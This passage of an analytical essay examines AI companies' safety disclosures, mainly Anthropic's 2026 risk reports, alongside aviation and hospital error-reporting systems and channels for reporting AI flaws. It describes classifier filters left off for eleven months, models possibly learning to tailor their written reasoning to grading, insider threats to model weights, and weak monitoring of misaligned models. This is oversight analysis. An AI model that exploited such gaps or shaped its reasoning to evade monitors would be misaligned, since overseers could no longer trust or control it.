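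A similar policy for AI companies would work only if there were penalties to reduce. The White House accord is voluntary, so a company that admitted breaking it would gain nothing from leniency. The policy would also need inspectors who could find serious weaknesses without the company's help, because otherwise companies would still be better off staying silent.

Private lawsuits would remain a problem, because a regulator cannot waive what a company owes to its customers or shareholders. Schwarcz and colleagues propose a way to deal with this problem. They would protect the material that investigators produce after a breach, whether or not a lawyer hired the investigators, and in return require the firm to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. An AI company's engineers could then write down everything they thought had gone wrong, and its customers would still get the evidence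 they needed to hold it responsible. But if the company's lawyers decided which evidence it had to disclose, they could leave out the same findings that they now ask investigators not to write down.

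## What AI companies admit in their own reports

In August 2026 Anthropic admitted that, for eleven months, about 50,000 contractors had been able to use its models without the filters meant to stop people from getting help with biological weapons. It did so in a 186-page assessment of the dangers its own models pose, although no leniency policy rewarded the admission.

Anthropic published its first assessment of this kind, the *Risk Report* (2026), in February. In it, the company set out to judge its activities as a whole, including its safeguards and the models it used only internally. It planned to publish a new report every three to six months. The second, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, covers the same four dangers.

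| Danger | Rating published in February | Rating published in August |
|---|---|---|
| AI models undermining the organizations that use them | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| AI speeding up research dangerously | Very low | Low, with less confidence |
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low, and February's rating revised to low |
| New chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

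These labels are less precise than they look, so the facts behind a rating are more useful than the rating itself. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that anyone has strictly defined the difference between "very low" and "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised its rating for models that undermine organizations because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic also wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low", and that senior staff disagreed about the change.

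### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that block an exchange if it appears to concern harmful biology. The company first released models with these classifiers in May 2025. Until April 2026, however, the classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and judge their answers. Contractors generated about 133 million exchanges in that time.

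Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted the people, but The Next Web quotes Anthropic's admission that many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers the company worries about. A setting intended only for internal use had turned off the filters and kept the system from recording the exchanges they would have caught, so anyone who checked the usual records would have seen nothing wrong.

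In its February report, Anthropic listed "manual vetting of users with classifier guard exemptions" among its protections. This may have been true of customers it had deliberately exempted from the filters. But a forgotten setting had also exempted tens of thousands of other people, and nobody at Anthropic had vetted them. That gap had been open for about nine months when Anthropic published the report.

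Anthropic later wrote that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Even if its staff described the filters accurately everywhere they looked, the report could still have given a false picture of the company because it overlooked those platforms.

More testing of the filters would not have helped. Anthropic rewarded outsiders for finding ways to trick them, but that shows how well a filter works when it is on. To check whether it is on, someone has to try every route to the model with a harmless message that the filter should block. This requires a complete list of routes, which Anthropic didn't have.

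A company could check for unlisted routes by comparing the total number of exchanges with the number that passed through its filters. Staff could count the total because every exchange uses computing power. If the two numbers differed, there would be a route that nobody had listed, though staff might still not know where it was.

Anthropic had also been wrong about faults it thought it had fixed. It tries not to grade models on their written reasoning during training, because a model could learn to write whatever earns a good grade. Zvi quotes its admission that it thought it had removed almost all sources of accidental grading, but then found more. This error affected between 0.2% and 5.1% of training episodes for the models it listed. Anthropic also found that it had again trained models on transcripts it had meant to exclude. The filters for those transcripts had been misconfigured for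 several generations of models without anyone noticing.

### What the transcript review could rule out

Anthropic then tried to find out whether anyone had misused the unfiltered models. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to screen everything people had typed on the platforms during the eleven months for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts.

| Who produced the flagged transcripts | Number | How many staff read |
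|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not reported |
| Red-teamers, who test safeguards by asking for dangerous material | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though they did find a handful of conversations that could have served either good or bad purposes. This is strong evidence against widespread misuse. Suppose Claude Sonnet 5 would catch any one dangerous conversation 80% of the time. If there had been five, the chance of missing all of them would have been tiny:

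0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 ≈ 0.0003

If there had been only one conversation, however, the chance of missing it would have been 20%. The 80% figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that each miss is independent, though a person who disguised the subject of one conversation would probably disguise the others too.

AI searches can miss many transcripts. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its July search of its cybersecurity tests missed a fourth incident because the search had overlooked a whole set of transcripts.

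The red-teaming transcripts leave more room for doubt. Red-teamers ask for dangerous material as part of their job, so an attacker in that role would look like a diligent employee. Anthropic wrote that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got hired by one of its vendors, and The Next Web notes that a red-teaming role would have been enough. If five of the 378 transcripts had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have had about a 66% chance of including none of them:

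(348 × 347 × 346 × 345 × 344) ÷ (378 × 377 × 376 × 375 × 374) ≈ 0.66

Anthropic may have had other ways to check these transcripts, such as comparing them with the instructions each tester had received.

Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the danger to the public, partly because most of the conversations were short. But finding it made Anthropic think it more likely that there were similar gaps it didn't know about. It then revised February's risk rating for known weapons from very low to low. This was better reasoning than that of NASA's managers, who had taken each safe flight as a sign that the damage to the O-rings was tolerable. Anthropic found no harm but still decided that it had underestimated the risk.

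In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic about another failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had obtained a digital key to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took model weights or customer data. But the route had been open for several weeks without the company noticing.

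### Attackers outside the scope

According to a post on a security blog, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic designed its current protections for model weights to stop theft by cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. The protections do not cover sophisticated insiders or states that attack through previously unknown flaws. The company acknowledged in the August report that no frontier AI company, itself included, could currently stop such attackers.

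The Financial Times reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, the level at which a company should be able to stop criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders. This roughly matches what Anthropic had said about itself, since defending against leading state-backed groups belongs to SL4. The report also supports, for OpenAI, Anthropic's claim about its competitors, which Anthropic could not check itself.

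In its February report, Anthropic distinguished marginal risk, which is the danger a company adds to what other developers already create, from absolute risk, which is the danger if every developer behaved the same way. Anthropic's customers may be reassured that its competitors are no better protected, but nobody else should be, because a weakness that all companies share can look small when measured as marginal risk and large when measured as absolute risk.

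Suppose five companies have equally good models, and each has a 10% chance of losing its weights to a foreign state in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

If five AI companies each had an independent 10% chance of suffering a theft, the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Making one company perfectly secure would lower that chance to 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, so each company could truthfully say that it adds less than seven percentage points to the total. These figures are invented, but they show why "nobody else does better" is a poor defence when a thief needs to succeed only once.

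Anthropic has recommended a higher security standard than the one it meets. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that the company thinks the whole industry should protect model weights against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and names RAND's SL4 as the standard. A company can reasonably ask for a rule that it would struggle to follow alone, but the recommendation means that Anthropic regards the attackers it leaves out of scope as a real danger.

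The August report lists ten measures that protect the weights, such as limits on how much data can leave the network and a rule that two people must approve access. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* points out that Anthropic redacted caveats to six of the ten without identifying which six. Anthropic had a good reason, because this information would be useful to a thief. But it means readers can't assess the weaknesses in more than half of the measures.

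### Who counts as an insider

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will manage the dangers of more capable models. In an earlier version, the company promised to protect model weights against corporate espionage and "basic insider risk", which it defined as the risk from insiders who had no access to systems that process the weights. The promise did not cover people who had such access, although they were the best placed to steal the weights.

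Critics then asked about the cloud companies whose computers run Anthropic's models. Executives at companies such as Google and Microsoft, some of which compete with Anthropic, might be able to reach the weights on their companies' machines. One defender of the policy replied that this threat was out of scope. A critic objected that the policy would then not cover hundreds of people with both a motive and an opportunity to steal the weights. On this reading, if one of those executives copied the weights to a personal computer, Anthropic might not have to count it as a security failure.

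The policy can also be read more strictly, with "insiders" meaning only Anthropic's own employees and the cloud companies' staff counting as suppliers. Suppose an administrator at a cloud company can copy the weights without anyone noticing. Whether Anthropic meets its standard then depends on how the administrator is classified, even though the weakness in the network is the same. Anthropic meets the standard and has nothing to report if she counts as a sophisticated insider, but fails to meet it if she counts as a supplier's employee who spies for a competitor.

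Part of the confusion comes from the word "access". A cloud company needs permission to run the machines that hold the weights, but not to take away a copy. One suggestion in the debate was to limit the exclusion to people who may move weights to new machines or work on them without extensive logging, which would leave out far fewer people.

No company can defend against everyone, and Anthropic was more honest to state an exclusion than to call its models simply "secure". The exclusion would be easier to judge if the company also said how many people it covers, because several hundred employees of other companies pose a very different risk from ten trusted engineers.

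### METR's reviews

METR, the independent evaluator, has reviewed parts of both reports. It mostly accepted Anthropic's conclusions but found the arguments for them too weak.

In February Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, then its best model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR (2026) judged the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how the model was used, which METR criticized for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

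One answer may not matter much, but small surveys can easily miss a minority view. If one employee in ten believed that the model could do a researcher's job, a survey of 15 people would still have a 21% chance of finding nobody who thought so:

0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21

This example is invented, but it shows why a survey in which nobody reports a problem may mean little.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because its own tests had since shown that the model could not do research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating one of those fields. Anthropic's conclusion was therefore probably right, but some of the best evidence for it appeared only after the company had released the model.

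METR also published a second version of its review that accounted for the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report, but it advised readers to use the original. That was sensible, because a company that corrects its report after a review can otherwise look as if it had been right all along.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR wrote in October, in their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, that the risk from misaligned models had probably been low in July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or training, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, the low rating depends mainly on limits that Anthropic is trying to overcome with each new model.

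The disagreement in November was about whether Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's policy treats it as an early warning if AI doing the research doubles the pace of AI progress. In August the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold by July 15.

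METR separately estimated that the pace of progress had roughly doubled compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says the true figure could have been anywhere from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. With a range that wide, Anthropic and METR could both be right about the data. They disagree about what to do under that uncertainty. Because a warning is useful only if it comes early, there is a good case for acting once it is plausible that a threshold has been crossed.

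### What redactions do to the public version

METR has usually seen more than the public has. In 2025 it reviewed a pilot version of Anthropic's reports and found that the redactions were justified on balance and accurately marked (METR, 2025). For a later report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users, METR saw the unredacted text and received answers to more than two dozen questions, then assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria (METR, 2026).

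Anthropic could redact any passage of the October review or veto its publication. It did neither, although Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after hearing its comments. Anthropic could redact only non-public information from the November review, and METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the review's findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

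In its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR warns that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions are missing. Anthropic's reason for leaving them out was that publishing them could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, though they still can't check the argument.

Redactions can also make a company look better than it is. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even an honest company will redact more bad news than good, because attackers have more use for its weaknesses than for its strengths. The public version of a security assessment will therefore tend to be too favourable whatever the company's motives, and only a reviewer who has read the full version can say by how much.

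Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents, messages and code, and asked it whether the section on misalignment misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The model's review took 24 minutes. According to The Next Web, the review called the section candid overall but described one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents about how its models behave, when the company could have published a less detailed version.

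Anthropic said the criticisms were fair and published them, but did not revise the report to address them. The reviewer was Anthropic's own model, which is hardly independent, and the model acknowledged the conflict of interest in the review. Still, the criticisms are specific enough for an outside reviewer with access to the redacted incident to check.

### What the other companies publish

The Next Web wrote in August that none of Anthropic's competitors had published anything comparable about their own safeguards. OpenAI has come closest with its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, which in some ways goes into more detail than Anthropic's accounts of its own incidents. But OpenAI wrote that report after the break-in had already become public, while nobody outside Anthropic seems to have known about the missing filters before the company disclosed them.

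OpenAI also publishes a safety report with each major launch, which can include frank descriptions of a model's dangers. Axios reported that OpenAI delayed Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. But a report on one model is unlikely to reveal a fault elsewhere in the company, such as a contractor platform without filters.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's launch reports before he resigned, wrote in an essay that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" (quoted in Zvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*). He put much of the blame on culture, which a launch report would not normally describe, so someone could write such a report honestly and still think the company was being reckless.

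The public knows less about Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, although Meta has admitted to test incidents of its own. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined whether AI agents inside these companies might start operating outside the companies' control. METR wrote that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report disclosed. xAI did not take part. According to Zvi, its founder, Elon Musk, has said that xAI has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety.

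METR's pilot is a better basis for comparison than the companies' own publications, because one evaluator asked all four companies about the same danger in the same month. But METR did not set out to test how well the companies would withstand thieves. To compare them on that, outsiders still have to use a periodic report from one company, an incident report from another, and a few public remarks from the rest.

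### Costly candour or selective admission

One can read Anthropic's reports as costly candour, in which the company tells the truth because it thinks it should, even though this gives critics and competitors material to use against it. One can also read them as selective admission. On that view, the company confesses to faults that do it little harm, and the trust it gains makes people more willing to let it set its own rules. The two readings lead to different expectations:

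| | Costly candour | Selective admission |
|---|---|---|
| Which faults the company publishes | Some that it has not fixed, or that did harm | Mostly faults that it has fixed and found harmless |
| What reviewers find in the full record | Nothing worse than secrecy from attackers can explain | Embarrassing facts that would have been safe to publish |
| What happens when one of its own limits starts to bind | It keeps the limit and accepts the cost | It rewrites the limit |
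| What happens when bad news becomes more expensive | It goes on publishing | Its reports become vaguer |

The faults Anthropic chose to admit partly support both readings. It had closed the filter gap and found no clear misuse before it told anyone, so that admission was safer than it sounds. But it also admitted that it could not stop the most capable states from stealing its models, a weakness it has not fixed. Zvi, who often criticizes the company, credited it with revealing embarrassing failures that it did not have to disclose. He was less comfortable with its statement that these were only a "representative sample", because nobody outside the company can check that.

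Anthropic redacted one incident completely, which is some evidence of selective admission if Mythos 5's review was right that a less detailed version would have been safe to publish. Some of Anthropic's replies to Congress are also some evidence of it. Rep. Casar's office complained that the company had not fully answered whether anyone had warned it that its models might break into real systems. An early warning would be more embarrassing than the incidents, and it is hard to see how attackers could use the answer. Anthropic may have had other reasons for not answering fully, such as being unsure who had said what.

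The strongest evidence for selective admission is a change in Anthropic's policy. The policy used to set a threshold for models that could "significantly help" people develop new chemical or biological weapons. By August, the threshold covered only models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic wrote that its models might significantly help such people but did not meet the new threshold. The narrower threshold could still be better, since a good textbook also helps. But Anthropic itself decided to change the threshold, at about the time the old one might have applied.

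Other decisions had large downsides for Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Zvi, describes an exchange in which the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited its delay in releasing Mythos and its very strict biology filters. He also conceded that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each. The same is true of almost any admission, so it helps to say in advance what each interpretation of a company's motives predicts.

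The public record fits a mixture of the two. Anthropic has been unusually open about what went wrong, but it still decides how to rate the seriousness of those faults, what counts as crossing a limit and who may see what it has not disclosed. It has given up some of that control by letting METR publish criticism. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of the board, can also demand an outside review of the risk reports, but had not done so by August.

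Anthropic's next risk report, due by about February 2027 on the company's own schedule, will be a better test of its candour, because it has filed to sell shares to the public and bad news would now do it more financial damage. If that report is as specific as the last one, it will be much harder to dismiss the company's candour on the grounds that it had little to lose. The evidence would still not be conclusive, because securities law also gives companies that sell shares to the public a reason to disclose their problems.

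### Why counting admissions misleads

The number of faults an AI company admits depends on how many it has, how many of those it finds and how many of those it reports. Ranking companies by this number is therefore unreliable, whether readers favour the shortest list or, because they admire candour, the longest.

The number of faults a company publishes doesn't reliably show how many it has or how careful it is. Suppose one company has 20 serious faults, finds 15 and publishes 12. A second has 100, finds 30 and publishes 3, so its list is a quarter as long although it has five times as many faults. A third has 200, finds 60 and publishes 12, so its list is as long as the first company's.

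Companies also count failures differently. Anthropic described the filter gap as one failure, although it lasted eleven months and affected 133 million exchanges. Another company might publish ten minor incidents that together affected fewer people. A ranking that favours short lists would also reward companies for searching less for failures.

It is more informative to ask who discovered each fault, how long it had lasted, and whether the company then looked for the same mistake elsewhere. Anthropic did poorly on how long the filter gap lasted and well on what it did afterwards. Outsiders do not have enough information to answer these questions for most of the other companies.

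## Practices that make it safer to report a weakness

Hospitals also have trouble interpreting counts of admitted mistakes. In the early 1990s Amy Edmondson, a researcher at Harvard, joined a study of errors in giving drugs to hospital patients to find out whether well-run teams made fewer of them. She surveyed eight units about their managers and teamwork, while trained investigators separately recorded the errors they could detect.

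She expected the better-led units to have fewer errors and found the opposite. According to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her 1996 paper, investigators detected more errors in units whose members thought highly of their nurse manager. CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior* reports that the best units appeared to make over ten times as many errors as the worst.

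Edmondson adjusted for how ill the patients were, in case hospitals had been sending the sickest ones to the best units, and the relationship between better units and higher error counts became slightly stronger. To check whether staff in the good units were less afraid to mention their errors, she had a second researcher observe each unit and interview its nurses, without telling him the error counts or her hypothesis. In the two units with the highest counts, nurses told him that mistakes were normal and that they weren't afraid to tell the manager. In a more punitive unit, according to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001), a nurse who had made a mistake was "made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad".

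The number of errors on record is the number that staff make, multiplied by the share that comes to light. Suppose one unit makes 40 errors, of which 5% come to light, and another makes 25, of which 80% do:

40 × 0.05 = 2

25 × 0.8 = 20

The second unit looks ten times worse although it makes fewer errors. These figures are invented, because nobody knows how many errors the eight units really made. The study is good evidence that fear can lead people to hide errors, but it covered only eight units and doesn't show that the open ones made fewer errors.

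When a firm's count of reported weaknesses rises, staff may be becoming more honest, or its security may be getting worse. Managers can get some idea of which by looking at failures too conspicuous to hide. If reports of near misses rise while outages and break-ins stay level, greater honesty is the more likely explanation.

Edmondson told Harvard Magazine that the differences were between small work groups, typically of four to 20 people, not between whole organizations. An AI company could have a candid security team and a fearful training team, and a company-wide survey would average their answers.

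### The furniture company's teams

The open units had what Edmondson called psychological safety, a shared belief within a team that its members can admit errors or raise problems without being punished or humiliated. To measure it, she surveyed 427 members of 51 teams at an American office furniture manufacturer for *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999). She asked whether they agreed with statements such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team". She also asked how often their team sought feedback, talked about errors and tried new methods, activities she called learning behaviour.

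Team members' ratings of their team's psychological safety and learning were closely correlated, at 0.80 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Some of this probably came from asking the same people both questions, since someone who likes her team may praise everything about it. Edmondson therefore also surveyed managers outside each team who received its work. Psychological safety had a lower but still substantial correlation of 0.60 with these managers' ratings of the team's learning, and a correlation of 0.47 with their ratings of its performance.

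Teams that were confident in their own ability were no more likely than others to show learning behaviour once Edmondson accounted for psychological safety. A security team that considers itself the best in the industry may be no more willing than others to discuss its mistakes.

The survey covered one company at roughly one time, so it can't prove that psychological safety causes learning. Teams that learn well may instead come to feel safe because things go well for them. It is also easier to admit a mistake about a chair than one that exposed a company's most valuable secrets.

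### How pilots report their own mistakes

How managers react to bad news can make it safer to report, but employees may still fear a regulator. American aviation has dealt with that fear since the 1970s.

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountain, and everyone on board died. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake there six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. The United pilots told their company, which warned its other pilots. But according to NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, there was no way to share the warning with other airlines.

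The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a national reporting programme in 1975. It soon realized that pilots would not readily admit mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so it asked NASA, which had no power to punish them, to receive the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976, and the FAA pays for it.

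The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out what happens to a report:

1. A pilot, mechanic, air traffic controller or anyone else describes what happened on a form. A strip on the form carries the person's name and contact details.
2. NASA checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If it does, NASA passes it to the authorities with the name attached.
3. For any other report, NASA can use the strip to contact the person with questions. It then stamps the strip with the date and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy.
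4. Analysts delete everything that could identify the person or anyone else in the report.
5. If the danger is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA and others who can act on it.

NASA publishes reports in a public database and prints excerpts in a newsletter. Its analysts are mostly retired or working aviation specialists, but NASA does not let them hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

The receipt gives people a reason to report. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still investigate and formally find that the pilot broke a rule. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the pilot can prove reporting the violation to NASA within ten days. The violation must also be inadvertent, and the FAA must not have found that the pilot broke its rules in the previous five years. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or events that show a lack of competence.

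The FAA may not ask for reports made to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs, or use them as evidence, unless they concern crimes or accidents. In 2021 the FAA stated that nobody had breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

### What the reports can show

The system had received more than 2.3 million reports by April 2026, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). NASA had issued over 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. NASA also credits the system with contributing to several changes in how crews fly, including a 1981 rule against unnecessary cockpit conversation during critical stages of flight.

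These are signs that people use the system and that regulators pay attention to the reports, but NASA concedes that nobody can know how many lives it has saved. Aircraft, radar and training also improved over the same 50 years, and no randomized trial has separated their effects from those of confidential reporting. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking*, a study of 2,208 voluntary reports by European airline pilots, offers more direct support. It found that confidential reporting helped people learn from incidents, but that opportunities to learn were still lacking, especially when a pilot's poor decision had caused the incident.

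The reports can't be used to calculate accident or incident rates. The FAA warns that nobody verifies most of them, that many people never report, and that some may report mainly to reduce their own culpability. In February 2026, mechanics sent 260 of the 8,846 reports, or about 3%. The low share could mean that maintenance rarely goes wrong, that there are fewer mechanics than pilots, or that mechanics have less to gain from a waiver.

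NASA received over 100,000 safety reports in 2023 and took the increase as a sign of a healthy safety culture, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. Edmondson's hospital study makes that interpretation plausible, but air traffic had also recovered from the pandemic by then, and more flights will produce more reports even if people are no more willing to report problems.

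NASA was already running this system when its own managers accepted damaged O-rings on the space shuttle. Evidently, an organization that handles other people's admissions of weakness well can still mishandle its own.

### Just culture and blameless reviews

Airlines also run reporting programmes of their own, and here the person who reads a report may work for the same company as the person who made the mistake. Many airlines have adopted an approach called just culture. Nichanian, Li and Braithwaite describe it as protecting people who report an honest error or an unsafe condition. It does not protect everyone, and a common version distinguishes three kinds of conduct:

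| Conduct | Example in an AI company | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | An engineer mistypes a setting and connects a test to the internet | Support the engineer and make the mistake harder to repeat |
| Risky habit | A team skips the connection check because it has never found anything | Explain the danger and remove the reason for skipping it |
| Recklessness | A manager knows that the test is connected and runs it anyway to meet a deadline | Discipline |

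To tell an honest error from something worse, managers often ask whether a colleague with the same training would have done the same in that position. Although this is a fair way to judge a person, it works poorly for judging a practice that colleagues share. At NASA, for example, almost any engineer might have accepted the O-ring damage, because accepting it had become normal.

Software companies use a related method, the blameless review, after outages and security incidents. The people involved reconstruct what each of them saw and did, and ask why each decision seemed sensible at the time. They usually identify people by role instead of by name. The review ends with a list of changes, each with an owner and a due date.

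Such a review would suit OpenAI's decision to let a test continue after the alert of June 27, 2026. Asking what the on-call staff could see, and whether they had authority to stop the test, might lead to clearer rules, such as the ones OpenAI is now writing. Asking who made the decision would only identify someone and perhaps get them dismissed.

### Whether anyone is still accountable

Critics object that people take less care if they don't expect punishment. They may be right, but punishment also discourages reports. Suppose staff make 100 errors when managers do not punish honest ones, and report 80% of them. Harsh punishment makes them more careful, so they make only 90, but they now report 20%. The errors that managers never hear about are

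100 × 0.2 = 20 without punishment

90 × 0.8 = 72 with it

The stricter firm has fewer errors but more than three times as many hidden ones. Nobody has measured these quantities in an AI company, and with other numbers the stricter firm could do better, particularly if errors are easy to detect without a report. Punishment therefore makes more sense for misconduct that leaves clear records, such as copying model weights, than for mistakes that only the person who made them would notice.

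Aviation's protections are also narrower than the objection assumes. The aviation lawyer Tyler Conklin writes that airline programmes were never meant to let people "hide under a blanket of absolute immunity". When the FAA moved to narrow NASA's waiver in 1979, critics told Congress that this would be a return to ignorance. But the system has received most of its reports since then, so people will evidently report mistakes without complete immunity.

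A better objection is that somebody has to decide what counts as reckless. If managers decide, they can excuse a valued engineer and punish a troublesome one for the same act, and they are unlikely to call their own decisions reckless. A panel that includes employees' representatives and someone from outside the company would be more credible, especially if it published anonymized summaries of its decisions.

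Blameless review also suits mistakes better than deliberate choices. OpenAI's executives were setting a priority when they told two worried employees that testing had to go as fast as possible. A review that called this a "communication failure" would protect the people with the most power to change it. For the same reason, a company cannot declare itself blameless in public. Anthropic may reasonably decline to punish an engineer over its test incidents, but the organizations whose systems its models entered never agreed to excuse Anthropic.

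Pierobon (2026), in *Trusting the Process*, argues that voluntary reporting works only if people believe a report will bring a meaningful response. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, studied cockpit recordings from accidents and concluded that speaking up to a superior is not enough, because the superior also has to listen. Making OpenAI's employees feel safer speaking up would therefore have done little about the warnings managers had already heard.

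### Channels for outside researchers

An outsider who finds a flaw needs to know where to report it and whether the company might sue. A vulnerability disclosure policy names a contact and lists the systems that researchers may test. A bug bounty also pays researchers for the flaws they report. Legal safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. It matters because breaking into a computer system without permission is a crime in many countries, even with good intentions.

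In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined what 264 AI vendors tell outside researchers. The vendors ranged from developers of leading models to makers of data tools.

| What the company offers | Share of the 264 |
|---|---|
| Payment for valid reports | 40% |
| A disclosure policy without payment | 16% |
| Only a contact address | 8% |
| No public channel | 36% |

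Although 64% of the companies had some channel for reporting weaknesses, only 18% mentioned AI vulnerabilities. Even that figure overstates their openness, because it includes companies that mention AI vulnerabilities only to say they don't accept reports of them. The earliest example the researchers found was from 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bug bounty. Developers of AI models did better. About half mentioned AI vulnerabilities, and only 8% had no reporting channel.

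Companies were most willing to accept reports of flaws that resemble ordinary security problems. Every company that mentioned unauthorized access to data through an AI system accepted reports of it. Only three of the 11 that mentioned jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its restrictions, accepted reports of them. Google explained that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. That is a sensible reason not to pay for every jailbreak, but someone who finds a reliable way to get weapons instructions out of a model still needs somewhere to report it. Some companies provide a separate channel for this.

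Safe harbour was much more common in policies that mentioned AI (67%) than in those that did not (18%). In total, roughly 54 companies offered it, about one in five of the whole sample, so researchers have no published promise to rely on at the rest.

A promise of safe harbour covers only the company's own systems, so one from OpenAI couldn't protect Hacktron's researchers from legal action by the maker of the forum software they used to reach OpenAI. The promise also doesn't bind prosecutors, although they would have a harder time arguing that a researcher lacked permission.

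Piao and colleagues studied policies, not how companies handle the reports they receive. Having a reporting channel is only a minimum, since the Objective-See Foundation's report stalled in OpenAI's bounty programme.

### One report for several companies

A flaw in one company's model often also affects its competitors' models. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, from developers, security agencies and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels existed. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports, and the longest form had 53 fields.

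A study found little evidence that AI developers shared the reports they received with competitors. A researcher who discovers a flaw in five companies' models therefore has to report it five times, on five different forms. If she stops after the first, the other four companies don't get the warning, just as TWA didn't before its crash.

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a form that has six required questions and can send one report to several developers, agencies and databases. The researcher chooses who receives the report, or can download it without sending it to anyone. FLARE-AI does not store reports by default, which leaves less for an attacker to steal. Several organizations have agreed to connect to it.

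The tool removes a nuisance, which may be enough for a busy researcher, but it gives her no legal protection and can't make a company respond. Longpre and colleagues have tested it with security researchers and changed it to address their complaints, but they haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

### Protection for employees

Employees know about weaknesses that no outsider could find, and they have more to lose by revealing them. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because these focus on illegal activity, and many of the dangers that worried them were not yet regulated.

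The letter came weeks after reporters revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice. The signatories asked AI companies to give up such agreements and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also wanted companies to tolerate open criticism and not to retaliate against someone who went public with confidential information after other routes had failed.

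The letter was a request and protected nobody. Since then California and the European Union have put some protections into law, and Congress has considered a bill.

| | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
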